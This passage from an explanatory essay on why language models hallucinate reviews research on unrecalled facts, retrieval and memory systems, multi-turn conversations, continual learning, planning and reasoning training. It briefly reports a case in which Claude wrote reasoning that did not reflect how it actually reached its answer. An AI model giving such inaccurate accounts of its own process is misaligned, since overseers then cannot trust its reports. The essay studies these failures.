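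Luck probably doesn't explain all the recoveries. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success by luck, the share of recovered questions would rise from 40% after ten wordings to 79% after 30, whereas Kim and colleagues found that their classifications had largely settled after about ten. They describe the share of unrecovered errors as an upper bound on what the model cannot reach, because another wording might always succeed. A larger share could be missing from the weights, since some of the "recovered" facts may be missing too.

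The two groups responded differently to attempts at correction. Kim and colleagues tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, none of which had access to the reworded questions. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the unrecovered errors they detected, about 20%. This would be expected if many of those facts were absent. The share may be low because the added text did not always contain the missing fact.

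WikiProfile also tested Gemma 3 12B and found that the model had encoded just over half of the facts it could not recall directly. That share is roughly similar to the 62% of errors that rewording recovered across the two models, although the questions and tests were different. Both absent facts and failed recall are common in models of this size.

### Why wording can matter without changing the average

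Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text with more conversational versions across the 13 models. None of their 104 statistical tests showed a significant effect of wording, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues.

Those tests compared overall success rates. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in each of two wordings, but gets ten right only in the first wording and another ten right only in the second. A test comparing the success rates would find no difference, even though the result depended on the wording for 20 questions.

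Kim and colleagues also tested only questions that the model had first answered incorrectly, so they could not count correct answers that rewording would have made wrong. They tried up to 30 further wordings of each question, while Calderon and colleagues compared two. Rewording can therefore correct many individual answers without making a model more accurate overall. A user who rewords a question may get the right answer, but cannot tell which of the conflicting answers is correct.

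### Obscure and private facts

Neither study shows whether a fact like Kalai's birthday is absent or stored but not recalled. WikiProfile requires a passage that was probably in the model's training data, and there may be no such passage for an obscure date. Any question can be reworded, but with 365 possible dates, one correct answer in many attempts is weak evidence that the model stored the fact.

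A better test would give the model only the start of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token and compares the result with those from wrong first tokens of the same type and similar probability. If a model has stored a birthday of 26 March, it should complete "March" with "26" far more often than the one time in 31 expected from blind guessing. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) uses cues in a similar way to study words that a model has stored but fails to produce.

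Outsiders rarely know how often a fact appeared in a model's training text, but researchers can control this by inventing the facts. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) studies how low-precision arithmetic affects the learning of rare facts. It trains models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthday, a birthplace and four other details. Some people appear eight times, for instance, with the sentences reordered and reworded each time.

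The same design could separate absence from failed recall. Researchers would train a model on people who appear once, twice, eight times or more, and test it with bare questions, first-token cues, rewordings and thinking. Questions about people who never appeared would show how often guessing succeeds. If the model did no better than guessing on people who appeared once, whatever the cue, the single mention had left nothing it could use. If it beat guessing with cues but not with bare questions, the date was stored in the weights but the model could not recall it unaided. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer throughout would also show whether the model makes up more dates for people who never appeared or for people whose dates are stored but not recalled.

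Private facts, such as a birthday that no public document mentions, are absent from the training text, so we know without an experiment that the model has not stored them. Neither thinking nor rewording the question can recover them.

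## Does memory that lasts across conversations prevent false statements?

The answer to a one-off factual question does not depend on earlier conversations. The lack of persistent memory that LeCun criticizes therefore cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 got Adam Kalai's birthday wrong, since no earlier conversation had included the date.

Missing memory is a more plausible cause of three other kinds of error. A chatbot may invent something that a user supposedly said last month. It may give the user's old job title because it never recorded a promotion. An agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) may misstate what it did at the start if the task has outgrown its context window. Developers try to prevent such errors by letting models search outside sources, lengthening the context window, or saving notes between conversations. Researchers have tested all three methods, though often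 by counting failed tasks rather than false statements.

### Web search and retrieval

Search supplies facts that a model's weights lack, and it works very well on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. This is close to the highest possible score, since SimpleQA itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%.

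Their own test is harder. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and another model writes two follow-ups to each. Except on coding questions, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judge model looks up the source and checks whether it exists and supports the claim. For coding, the judge looks for invented packages and functions in the whole reply.

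| Hallucinated (%) | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but it did not help Claude with coding or GPT-5.2 with legal cases. The rates are high partly because the test counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it.

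Search was better at preventing invented references than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, although a model could still say that it had not read the paper.

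Commercial legal tools have had the same problem. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations for a product that retrieves documents before answering. In a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Those tools are now old, but Fan and colleagues tested newer models on 250 legal questions, 200 of them from this study, and about a third of the models' legal claims still failed with search turned on.

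### Long documents and long conversations

A longer text in the context window can make errors more common, even though keeping all earlier information there should reduce any errors caused by losing it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models with questions about things that did not exist in the documents supplied. With 32,000 tokens of text, seven of 35 models invented answers to fewer than 10% of these questions, and the best model did so for 1.19%. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. The effect of length varied widely, and a few models did better with longer texts.

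By contrast, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found no invented answers in 5,760 responses to questions about facts missing from the context, even when the context was long. The two tests used different documents and questions, so their results are hard to compare directly. Still, a long context evidently does not always cause a model to invent answers.

Conversations cause a different problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready, and gives the numbers in later turns.

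The researchers tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each setting. On average, performance was 39% lower in the split conversations than with the complete instruction. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting the instructions had removed little information.

A lack of persistent memory cannot explain this drop, because the earlier turns were still in the context window. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it. Their best attempts at each instruction were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

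Repeating the information recovered about half of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9 when it received all the information in one message, 59.1 when the user spread it over a conversation, and 76.6 when the user also restated everything at the end. That last message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. The model might therefore have done better if it had forgotten some of that conversation.

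Laban and colleagues measured failed tasks, but a failed task, such as writing a faulty program, does not necessarily involve a false statement. Fan and colleagues measured false claims directly and found that they became more common over three turns in tasks that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared later. But in coding, hallucinations became less common, probably because the later questions were narrower.

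Newer models still do worse as conversations continue. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, though the follow-ups may have been harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used the split-instruction design to test systems that retrieve documents on 750 questions. The drop was widespread, but for some systems much of it came from rewording the question into pieces, before any conversation had begun.

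Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because they misread what users want, not because they lack the ability to help. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report training results that fit this explanation in *Found in Conversation*. They trained small models to respond to an instruction split across several turns as they would to the complete instruction, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance without any added memory.

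### Notes kept between conversations

Most persistent memory systems store notes outside the model without changing its weights. After a conversation, a model extracts facts worth keeping and uses each one to add to, replace or delete an existing note. When the user later asks a question, software finds relevant notes and copies them into the context window. Each step can fail. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small model that overwrote a note about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

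Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested the steps separately. They simulated the lives of 20 users and their conversations with an assistant, and marked about 15,000 facts that a memory system should save. They asked 3,467 questions. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, each time using notes from one of six memory systems.

None of the systems scored above 62% for the accuracy of its notes, and most missed more than half of the changes in users' lives. Between 15% and 30% of the answers were false. Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in saving and updating notes carry over into answers.

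In a longer version of their test, which mixed in irrelevant conversations, a system called Mem0 saved hardly any of the facts.

| Mem0 | Shorter version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts saved | 42.9% | 3.2% |
| Questions answered correctly | 53.0% | 28.1% |
| Questions answered falsely | 19.2% | 17.3% |
| Questions left unanswered | 27.8% | 54.6% |

Correct answers fell by almost half, but false answers did not become more common. GPT-4o usually gave no answer to the questions it no longer got right, so its guess rate fell from 41% to 24%. A variant of Mem0 that links its notes in a graph also lost nearly all its memories. With that variant, false answers rose by less than 3 percentage points, while unanswered questions rose by about 20. Missing memories were therefore not enough to make GPT-4o hallucinate.

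Better memory did not make GPT-4o more cautious either. The best system, MemOS, saved 74% of the facts in the shorter version of the test and had the fewest false answers, 15%. But its guess rate was 46%, slightly higher than Mem0's. With MemOS, GPT-4o gave fewer false answers because it answered more questions correctly, not because it abstained more readily on the rest. Some of the researchers behind the test also developed MemOS, and the systems used different prompts for answering, so small differences between them mean little.

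Later systems have improved the notes more than the answers. *MemReader* (2026) reports saving 96.6% of the facts in this test and making 94.6% of the updates correctly, but MemOS still had the lowest rate of false answers. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models give remembered information too much weight, 61–62% of errors across three memory systems occurred after the system had found the relevant note.

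Storing more of a user's past sessions can also make answers worse. In *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated patients who consulted a medical assistant about 100 times over a year, then added about 200 sessions on other matters, such as relatives' illnesses. Accuracy fell from 52% to 39% for a method that relied on a long context, but by only about 1 percentage point for one that searched past sessions by similarity of meaning.

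### How a false note becomes a false answer

A memory system can also cause hallucinations. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saved a photo of a wallflower with a note calling it frangipani. When the user later asked which photos showed frangipani, the software retrieved the note because it matched the question. The model cited the note as evidence and chose the wrong photo. The answer agreed with the information in the context window, so checking one against the other would not have caught the error.

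To measure this effect, Jiang and colleagues began with questions that a system answered correctly. In 133 cases, they replaced the fact needed for the answer in the system's notes with a plausible false one, let the simulated conversations continue, and asked again. The system got 45% of the questions wrong, compared with 2% after a control edit that only reordered the sentences in the notes. In 80% of cases, the false information was still in memory at the end, despite later rewriting. Of the wrong answers, 97% quoted the altered note.

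A false note raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another note or a saved image did. Removing a fact did less harm than falsifying it, raising the error rate from 3% to 28%. In some of those errors, the system may have said it didn't know, which the scoring did not separate from giving a false answer.

False notes can begin as a model's own mistakes. The simulated assistants in *HaluMem* sometimes mentioned false details that the user never confirmed. In the shorter version, the memory systems ignored between 45% and 81% of these details and saved the rest. A model can then treat a hallucination from one conversation as evidence in the next. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent reusing an existing error and an agent writing new notes that are influenced by the error and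 can outlast it.

Rewriting notes creates further errors. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) finds that qualifications gradually change as a system repeatedly condenses its memories. "May be allergic to penicillin" could become "is allergic to penicillin". *EdgeMem* (2026) traces 27 failures and finds cases where rewriting had destroyed the evidence before anyone asked a question. It recommends storing the original conversation instead.

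False notes also cause problems outside the laboratory. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines an agent in everyday use and attributes all four of the agent's documented fabrications to bad material that the surrounding software had put in its context, such as error logs and old alerts. Four incidents in one system are too few to show how common this is.

A model may follow a misleading memory even when it can work out the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly associated the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent worked out the correct answer to a maths problem, 61, but then doubled it and answered 122.

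### Models that keep learning

A model could instead keep updating its weights after release, which is closer to human memory than a file of notes is. Researchers call this continual learning. Its main difficulty is that new learning can disrupt what the model learned before.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small model twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. By the end, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts if they had trained it by repeating each fact in the same words, compared with 46% if they had used varied examples.

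The study measured accuracy and examined the wrong answers, but it did not count abstentions. When the model answered wrongly about facts it could no longer use after repetitive training, 69% of its answers contained material from facts it had learned later. The model also retained traces of the forgotten facts, since it still gave statements of them a higher probability than before it learned them. Later learning therefore contributed to the model's false statements.

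Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measure hallucination more directly, defining it as a wrong answer to a question that the model previously answered correctly. They trained a model on both facts it knew and facts it did not. Its accuracy on other familiar facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. Training only on familiar facts caused no such drop. Penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier predictions reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

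New facts caused the most forgetting when they resembled old ones. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the new facts used random codes instead of names, they caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. This is evidence against the idea that the training simply taught the model to answer questions beyond its knowledge, because training on codes should have had the same effect.

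A model that learns from its users can also learn their mistakes. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a study of learning from a stream of claims, recommends checking claims before training on them and using retrieval for facts that change often. Continual learning could still prevent errors caused by outdated facts, but the study's experiments do not show that it makes models abstain more often when they don't know the answer.

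### An experiment to isolate persistent memory

Adding a memory system to a model usually gives it more facts as well. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep one model's weights fixed and compare its answers with and without a store of notes from earlier conversations. Some questions would be about facts in the notes, and others about conversations that never took place or facts that nobody had mentioned, such as Kalai's birthday. Every prompt would allow the answer "I don't know".

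If a memory store reduces false answers only when its notes contain the answer, the benefit comes from the added facts. Researchers could check this by pasting the same notes into the prompt as an ordinary document. With current systems, that should work about as well as the store, because their software also copies notes into the context window.

The experiment would need a control for hints. When a search of the store returns "no results", the model gets a hint that it lacks the answer, which may prompt it to abstain. The model without a store should get an equally clear reminder that it has no record of the subject. If the reminder alone reduced false answers as much as the store did, memory would not have been necessary for the reduction.

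Researchers could also remove single facts from the store or replace them with false ones, using reordered notes as a control, as Jiang and colleagues did. For long tasks, they could give an agent more work than its context window can hold and later ask what it did in the early steps. An agent without notes would give fewer correct answers. But missing memory would count as a cause of hallucination only if the agent also made more false claims about those steps when it was free to say that it no longer had a record of them.

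## Do weak planning and long reasoning cause false statements?

Stating a birthday takes no planning, so weak planning is unlikely to explain the dates that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai. It is a more plausible cause of false statements when a model has to work out the answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes unsupported premises from invalid inferences. An invented birthday is an unsupported premise. In one of the review's examples of an invalid inference, a model gave the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, then used the wrong number in later steps.

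Better planning could correct a faulty derivation, but it could not supply a fact the model lacks, such as a person's birthday. Invented facts and faulty derivations can be hard to tell apart. In puzzles about colouring the points of a network, models have invented a link that the puzzle did not contain and then reasoned correctly from it, which makes the invented link look like bad reasoning.

### Answering before working it out

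In 2023, chatbots usually answered a yes-or-no question with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed how answering first could produce false statements. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not a prime number, then said that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

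Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the right answer was always yes. Questions in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and those in the third asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another using 12 listed flights. The right answer in the last two sets was always no. A wrong answer therefore needed a false justification, such as a flight that was not on the list.

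In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%, and they justified every wrong answer. The researchers then showed each model the false claims from its own justifications in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers call such claims snowballed hallucinations. Once "No" is in the text, a likely continuation is a reason for "No", even if the reason is false.

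These percentages depend on the design of the test. Every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to say "no" about primes would get nearly all of them wrong. The same tendency would help it in the second conversation, where "no" was usually right. Testing the model on a matching set of true claims would show how much of the 87% came from recognising errors.

Telling the models to think step by step tests the cause better, because it changed the order of the reply but not the weights or questions. The models then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime-number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. This supports the prediction that a model makes fewer false statements if it plans its answer before writing it, at least when the answer can be worked out. But the instruction also gave the models more computation,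 so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra steps and how much from not answering early.

Thinking first did not stop errors from spreading. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. ChatGPT once wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, and then made up the third. Both models are now obsolete, and many newer ones think by default before they answer.

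### Combining several steps in one pass

A model produces each token in a single pass through its layers. If a question takes more steps than one pass can carry out, a model that answers immediately has to guess. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for the root causes of hallucination in such limits.

They studied function composition, which means applying one lookup to the result of another. To name John's grandmother on his father's side, a reader first finds John's father in a list of fathers and then finds that man in a list of mothers. In a transformer, attention heads do the looking up. Each head lets a token collect a weighted average of information from the other tokens. Suppose each list covers n people, and a layer has H heads that each pass on d numbers with p bits of precision. Peng and colleagues prove that a single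 layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

In the proof, three people share the work. Grace has the list of fathers, Faye has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question about John. Grace can tell Xavier who John's father is. Faye does not know which man Xavier will need, so her message has to describe her whole list. There are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. But a single layer passes on only H(d + 1)p bits from Faye's part of the prompt. If that is fewer than n log₂ n, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about at least one of them.

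For a model with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit doesn't apply until there are about 14,000 people. With 28,000 people, the proof guarantees only that the error rate is at least 17%.

The theorem also applies only to a single layer, while large models have dozens. An early layer can find the father and a later one his mother, much as Claude got from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Peng and colleagues point out that the same proof rules out even a plain lookup, such as where Einstein was born, if the answer has to appear at the last token. Models with many layers do such lookups all the time, so the theorem is weak evidence about how well they combine facts.

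The paper's result for many layers is more relevant, but it relies on an unproven but widely accepted conjecture about how much memory certain computations need. If the conjecture holds, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve every large problem of certain kinds in one pass. One kind involves deciding whether a chain of allowed steps leads from a start to a goal, as in Zhang and colleagues' flight questions. Nobody knows how large a problem has to be before the limit takes effect.

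Thinking lets a model complete longer derivations by using more tokens, because each token it writes gives it another pass that can read the earlier results. For example, a model can write down the name of John's father and then look up that man's mother. For long chains of lookups, Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs a number of thinking steps that grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)).

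Neither theorem explains the paper's own examples of mistakes. In January 2024, the researchers told three chatbots that Aig was the son of Bef and Caf was the son of Aig, then asked whether Aig had grandchildren. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard all said yes, although the prompt did not contain enough information to tell. The problem involved only two facts and the chatbots could reason step by step, so they were far from the proven limits. The correct response was to say that the information was missing, so this error resembles an invented birthday more than a failed derivation.

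### Shortcuts learned in training

A model may also skip steps because of how it learned them. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat facts as a network in which people are points and relations are links. Suppose a training text repeatedly describes Abraham as the father of Isaac and Isaac as the father of Jacob. Abraham and Jacob then often appear near each other, although no sentence connects them directly. A model might learn this association so strongly that it leaves out Isaac and gives Abraham as Jacob's father. The researchers call this path compression.

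Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on paths through artificial networks of 1,000 points. The models first learned to produce valid paths almost perfectly, then got worse with further training. Accuracy fell from 97% to 85% in a network with 50 tightly connected groups, and from 100% to 98% in one with ten. In a network where the researchers examined the errors, the most common was jumping to a point three links away. The models tended to skip points with few onward links and jump to points with many, and adding more layers did not help.

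In a version closer to ordinary language, the points were 500 invented people, and another model wrote short stories about their relations. The models were best at following complete paths early in training, then got worse even as their next-token predictions kept improving. Reinforcement learning that rewarded valid links reversed much of this decline. Training the models to imitate additional correct paths was less reliable and sometimes made the problem worse.

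Dai and colleagues also found an error they call path reuse. Given a list of links to use, models early in training ignored it and used other links from the full network. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it contradicts a supplied document in favour of what it learned in training.

The experiments show that training on next-token prediction can create false connections even when the data contain every link needed to avoid them. It is unclear how often this happens in large models, because these networks were tiny and the models went through the same data many times, which encourages overfitting. The errors depended on which points the training paths brought together, so path compression also fits the view that training statistics cause false statements.

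### Evidence that models plan

LeCun's claim that a language model produces one word after another without planning is too strong. In their circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Changing these features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

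Later studies suggest that this ability depends on model size. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words before it (backward planning). Detecting the later word in the model's activity is not enough to show planning, because the model might not use that information.

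The simplest test checks whether a model plans one word ahead. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and a model can choose "an" over "a" only if it has already selected "accountant". In tests of five Qwen3 models, the two smallest always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion weights, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off its features for the planned noun made the correct article less probable.

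The same models planned little when they wrote couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and activated those for a different sound, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme prepared for it no better than the original words did. The models usually seemed to look back for the rhyme sound only near the end of the second line.

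Other studies disagree about how widespread planning is. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds no sign of it when Gemma 2 2B completes the carrot couplet. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that, in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, information about the upcoming rhyme is concentrated at the line break only in the largest model tested. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports forward and backward planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The studies use different measures, and some detect information without testing whether the model uses it.

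Planning may also be unusually easy to find in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) found it in small models only for rhyme, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. According to the paper, models might plan computer code or recipes in ways its method cannot detect.

These results weaken the claim that hallucination comes from a lack of planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes but also named a paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write. Planning towards a wrong answer could also produce false statements. Hanna and Ameisen mention cases from the Anthropic study in which Claude planned for a particular answer and wrote reasoning that did not reflect how it reached that answer. GPT-4 likewise gave a false factor of 9,677 that fitted its earlier answer.

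### Carrying out a plan supplied in advance

A model can also make mistakes in carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured execution alone by supplying both the plan and the knowledge. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

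Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, answering without thinking, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Neither weak planning nor missing facts can explain these errors, because there was nothing left to plan and the dictionary stayed in the context window.

Under the compounding-error formula, small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. If accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the task went on.

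To find out why, they planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record had no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and greater size did not prevent this. The scoring checked only whether the model had added each new number correctly to the previous total, so a wrong starting total did not count as a new mistake. This is good evidence that errors in a model's own output can cause more errors, as the snowballing account predicts.

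Turning on thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate as usual at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their thinking did not refer to those answers. For models that did not think, removing the earlier turns also helped, but telling them to check their work did not fully fix the problem.

Thinking also let models carry out far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without intermediate text, none of the large models they tested got beyond six words. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

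A wrong total is a false statement, but adding numbers from a dictionary is an artificial task. In ordinary work, a model has more choices at each step and can often undo a mistake. The researchers report that errors also cause further errors in more realistic tests of agents, such as shopping on a simulated website.

### Does training models to reason make them hallucinate more?

In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported that the new models hallucinated two to three times as often as the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. If thinking corrects faulty derivations, training models to reason might be expected to reduce hallucination, but these results seemed to show the opposite. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced the figures and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared few details of the test.

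| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Guess rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the others if both of OpenAI's rates are shares of all the questions. On that reading, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but abstained much less. All three are reasoning models, so comparing them cannot show what effect reasoning has. Willison quotes a different explanation from OpenAI for o4-mini's results, which is that smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

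Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests. Li and Ng then examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to wrong steps in its reasoning. This sample could not show how often reasoning corrected an error, because it included only questions on which R1 did worse. The questions came from a test in which the models judged which of two answers was right and did not have to produce facts themselves.

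Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p and scores one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The random variation in the learning signal, relative to its average size, is then

√(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p)/p)

If p is one in a thousand, the variation is about 32 times the average, so learning is unstable. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never scores, so training cannot push it towards a better one. Li and Ng add that the model must vary its answers to find good ones, and that this raises the risk of hallucination. This last point is doubtful, because *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that basic reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied.

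Under such a reward, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Any resulting rise in guessing would come from the grading, as Kalai and colleagues argue, and not from reasoning itself. Li and Ng's remedy also changes the reward, adding a point for each reasoning sentence that the supplied evidence supports and subtracting one for each that it contradicts. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this improved mathematical performance and reduced hallucination.

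Yao, Liu and colleagues trace the differences to the kind and order of training in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025). They compared 12 reasoning models with the models they were trained from or closely related ones. The four that were trained first to imitate worked examples and then with reinforcement learning improved on both factual tests. Most models trained with only one of these methods got worse. The table shows one pair from each group, and the last two rows show the pairs with the largest average falls in their groups.

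| Training in reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo 7B base and RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Worked examples only | Llama 3.1 8B and distilled R1 | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

Yao and colleagues describe two ways that models' reasoning failed. Some models repeated the same flawed idea until they reached their length limit. Others gave an answer that did not match their reasoning. For example, one model concluded that Freddie Keppard founded a band but then answered Fred Hager. Repetition appeared in at most 18% of the wrong answers, and mismatches in less than 5%.

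The study also reports that after training with only one method, a model's confidence matched its accuracy less well, and a classifier could recover less information about correctness from the model's internal activity. The evidence for the classifier result is poor, because nine of the ten classifier scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a copying error.

A larger problem is that Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, which does not separate wrong answers from abstentions. A model that repeats itself until it reaches its length limit gives no answer, so it fails the question without hallucinating. Accuracy can also rise while false answers become more common, as probably happened with o3. The higher accuracy of R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 therefore does not show that R1 hallucinates less.

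This may help explain why the two studies disagree about R1 and V3. Li and Ng found that R1 hallucinated more than V3, while Yao and colleagues found that R1 was more accurate. Both studies compared the same two models, so differences in training cannot account for the disagreement, but they used different tests and counted different things.

More recent evidence has not settled the question. Yu and colleagues looked for a study in which a single change, with everything else held equal, improved a model's reasoning and made its factual statements less reliable. They examined 58 sources available by August 2026 and found none. Most comparisons changed the training data, rewards and training method together. Yu and colleagues note that the trade-off could still exist.

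Switching thinking on and off in one model avoids most of these problems, because the weights stay the same. Such experiments have found that thinking helps the model recall stored facts but also turns some right answers into wrong ones. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that longer thinking does not reliably improve factual accuracy. Yu and colleagues describe experiments in which hallucination rose and fell irregularly as models thought for longer, partly because the models' willingness to answer also changed. To isolate the effect of thinking, an experiment would have to count abstentions and test both facts the model can recall or work out and facts it cannot.

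### Models that prove theorems and invent facts

Current models can carry out derivations far longer than any in these experiments, and they have proved major theorems. Yet reasoning models still invent facts. When Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with thinking but without web search, it gave faulty references for 28% of its claims on research questions.

GPT-5.2 may not be one of the models that proved theorems, but the earlier GPT-5 already carried out by far the longest calculations in Sinha and colleagues' test. Strong reasoning is evidently not enough to stop a model from inventing facts. This counts against the claim that hallucination persists because models cannot reason, though weaker models may still make many false statements for that reason.

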